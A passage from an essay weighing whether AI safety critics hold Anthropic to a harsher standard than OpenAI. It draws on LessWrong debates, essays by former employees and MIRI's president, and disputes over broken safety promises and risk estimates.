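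The objection is good, but critics who count the harm from broken promises should also count the benefits of kept ones. Holden Karnofsky credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse. Unlike the company in the example, a real company that promised nothing would probably have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. It could deserve more blame overall, even though it broke no promises.

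The statement mixes the two kinds of blame. Calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" is a claim about danger, but the organisers single it out for how it presents itself. A reader who sees only the headline might conclude that OpenAI is safer. The organisers never argue this, and the Future of Life Institute's index gave Anthropic a slightly better grade than OpenAI.

#### The argument that Anthropic is more dangerous

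Some people think Anthropic is the bigger danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was relaying other people's views, and he didn't say how many researchers he meant. But those researchers could be right even if Anthropic is the more careful company.

How dangerous a company is depends on how likely it is to build superhuman AI first and how likely it is to lose control of that AI if it does. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic had a 50% chance of building it first and a 20% chance of then losing control, its risk of causing a catastrophe would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. If OpenAI's chances were 30% and 30%, its risk would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Anthropic would pose slightly more risk, despite being a third less likely to lose control, because it is more likely to build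 superhuman AI first.

Someone who is harsher on Anthropic for this reason is holding both companies to the same standard, provided they would be harsher on OpenAI if it took the lead. The argument also became more plausible in 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. But the argument depends on the exact numbers, which nobody knows. If OpenAI's chance of losing control were 35% instead of 30%, it would be the more dangerous company.

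### "Untrustworthy" compared with whom?

Users of the LessWrong forum had argued about such comparisons a year earlier. In a post on 28 November 2025, one user accused Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, backing away from promises and repeatedly shifting their positions "in OpenAI's direction". The user concluded that Anthropic was untrustworthy, and asked employees working to make its AI more capable to seriously consider stopping that work or to press the company for stronger governance.

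One reader agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that somebody should collect the evidence in one place, but called the conclusion "extremely low-resolution". The reader said the author should have specified whether Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, companies in general or people in general. The reader argued that a good critic picks a standard, defends it and shows where the company fell short. The reader also wanted critics to consider that leaders sometimes simply change their minds. About two-thirds of this reader's wealth was in OpenAI shares, so they had little financial reason to defend Anthropic.

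The author replied that a blunt conclusion can still be true, and that a system with many parts may simply be untrustworthy. The reader answered that people mostly drop nuance when they are trying to win a fight, and that nuance usually matters to anyone trying to understand what is going on.

Both had a point, because they were answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to believe Anthropic's next promise needs to know how well it kept its earlier ones, and OpenAI's record is irrelevant. Another commenter made roughly this argument, saying that the post was about whether to take leaders at their word, and that nobody should do so with any company. But someone choosing between jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI needs a comparison, as does anyone who claims that Anthropic deserves harsher treatment than its rivals.

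Other commenters disagreed about which standard was realistic. One pointed to financial auditing, where companies can go bankrupt if people stop trusting them, and wished AI companies faced the same pressure. An OpenAI employee thought many criticisms of both companies came from "unrealistic and naive world views". The employee was also glad Anthropic existed, because they didn't want OpenAI to have a monopoly.

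When someone asked where people could discuss OpenAI's trustworthiness properly, the employee said that OpenAI had "no shortage of critical press" and that its leaders appeared on panels and podcasts. This is partly fair, since newspapers covered OpenAI's exit agreements and shorter safety tests far more than similar conduct at Anthropic. But LessWrong readers who want to argue with a company can do so more easily with Anthropic, because its employees are often there to answer. Another commenter asked whether any OpenAI leader had ever faced a series of serious questions about why the company opposed regulation. No one gave an example, though the employee had already warned that they might not keep replying.

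Some of the disagreement was about how dangerous AI is. One commenter wrote that if catastrophe is unlikely, Anthropic has done a lot of good, because its models are both capable and well behaved and its leaders are more trustworthy than OpenAI's. If catastrophe is likely, the commenter wrote, none of that matters, because Anthropic has pushed everyone to build more powerful AI when they should be stopping. The commenter had moved from the second view to the first. Mowshowitz similarly thought in October 2026 that Anthropic looked great to people who believed its methods could solve the problem, but that things looked grim for every company if those methods couldn't.

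A person who thinks catastrophe is likely may often criticise Anthropic and hardly mention OpenAI, because they see no point in criticising a company that nobody in the conversation is defending. From the outside, this can look like a double standard.

### Critics who judge Anthropic by its own beliefs

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed the statement, and he published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* on the day Anthropic's shares began trading (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who tries has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Anthropic's leaders say they can't stop the race, so he thinks they should do everything in their power to help someone else stop it.

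Soares also accuses Anthropic of communicating in a "slimy" way. In September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". He had previously put it at around 25%, which most people would consider very high for a disaster on that scale.

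This criticism is based on Anthropic's own beliefs, so it's hard to level at a company whose leaders think AI is safe. But it does apply to OpenAI, even though Soares chose to write about Anthropic. His moral argument begins with the leaders of AI companies in general, who acknowledge a sizeable chance of disaster and continue anyway, and Sam Altman has signed a public warning about extinction from AI.

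*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong critique by CA23 (2026), explicitly compares Anthropic with OpenAI. CA23 argues that Anthropic is really following a three-part plan: race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause and use its lead to make AI safer, then finish building superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act". In AI safety, a pivotal act usually means one decisive action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

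CA23 first makes the case for this plan. Few people have proposed a complete route to lasting safety, and Anthropic's might be the best one if AI turns out to be easy to control. Commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and it has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. CA23 even calls it obvious that Anthropic's models misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's. It still concludes that the plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use.

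A month is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's better behaviour may make little difference when it matters most. This criticism is fair to Anthropic, since CA23 credits it with doing better than OpenAI and then questions whether its plan will work.

#### Is being better than OpenAI part of the problem?

Two former employees think it has been bad for Anthropic to compare itself with OpenAI. Despite its title, Ivan Vendrov's *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) is mostly a criticism. Vendrov argues that the company takes whatever actions increase its power as long as they don't make it look bad, or at least no worse than Altman. Vendrov thinks the staff sincerely want to be good in their own eyes and in the judgement of history, and that Anthropic has made serious sacrifices for this. But Vendrov also thinks an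 organisation of thousands can only pursue what its members agree looks good.

The essay compares this with how people defend empires. A defender of the Iraq war can say that Saddam Hussein's government was much worse than America's, which is true but doesn't justify the deaths. In the same way, Anthropic can be better than OpenAI and still do harm. Vendrov considers the reply that a less ambitious company would lose to its rivals, so the best anyone can do is seek power while staying a little more moral than they are. Vendrov rejects this, arguing that doing good means caring about something specific, and thinks OpenAI and Google fail the same test.

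Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of others, especially Altman and OpenAI, because it justifies building powerful AI by saying that it can't trust others to lead. Zarkesh also argues that the more charitable Anthropic's staff become about OpenAI, the harder they find it to justify their own work. Zarkesh didn't fully notice this bias until after leaving Anthropic, and then had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media.

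If Zarkesh is right, people inside Anthropic may hold OpenAI to a stricter standard than their own employer, and their friends in the safety community could pick up the same habit. Zarkesh, a former employee, offers personal experience rather than a measurement, but this is better evidence than speculation by people who never worked there. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for its recent sacrifices, so the criticism doesn't reflect a wholly negative view of the company.

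### Has the community turned against Anthropic?

Nolan describes an "acrimonious" break between Anthropic and the movement that helped create it. The safety community was among the company's closest allies for most of its five years, but some prominent members openly turned against it in the months before it sold shares. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to the crowd. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

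Part of this change may only be that the critics have become more visible. Habryka cited his doubts about Anthropic in 2023, before the company had much of a business. MIRI and PauseAI were never going to support a company that builds powerful AI, so their signatures are weak evidence that opinion has changed. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and a company that size attracts protesters and reporters whether or not its conduct has changed. The protesters' demand would have applied to OpenAI as well.

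Better evidence comes from individuals who changed their minds. Zarkesh believed in Anthropic when joining, but left doubting that the world was better off for its existence. In February, Calvin responded to a criticism of Anthropic by directing it at OpenAI, but by October was furious with Anthropic. Mowshowitz was friendlier to Anthropic than to OpenAI in 2024, but in 2026 accused Anthropic of breaking important promises.

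Anthropic's critics had new reasons to change their minds. Between February and October, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, gave Congress a misleading explanation of its break-ins and circulated a bill weaker than its public proposals. As these lapses added up, even a fair observer could have gone from silence to condemnation, and that change may look like sudden harshness.

Safety advocates have one new reason to be angry at Anthropic that doesn't apply to OpenAI. Politicians and reporters may well assume that Anthropic speaks for everyone who worries about AI, though few people would assume this of OpenAI. Adler told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". When Anthropic asks for a weak law, advocates who want a stronger one have to explain that it doesn't represent them. They can fairly complain more about Anthropic on this point without thinking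 that it behaves worse than OpenAI.

Opinions have also moved the other way, as with the writer who regretted being "too critical of Anthropic specifically." And some critics of Anthropic have become kinder to OpenAI. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which AI companies usually guard closely, without any assurance that its competitors would follow. Zarkesh called this a "true olive branch." Zarkesh acknowledged that OpenAI may have proposed publishing such figures as a way to slow the industry because it would help OpenAI compete, but still gave the company credit for going first.
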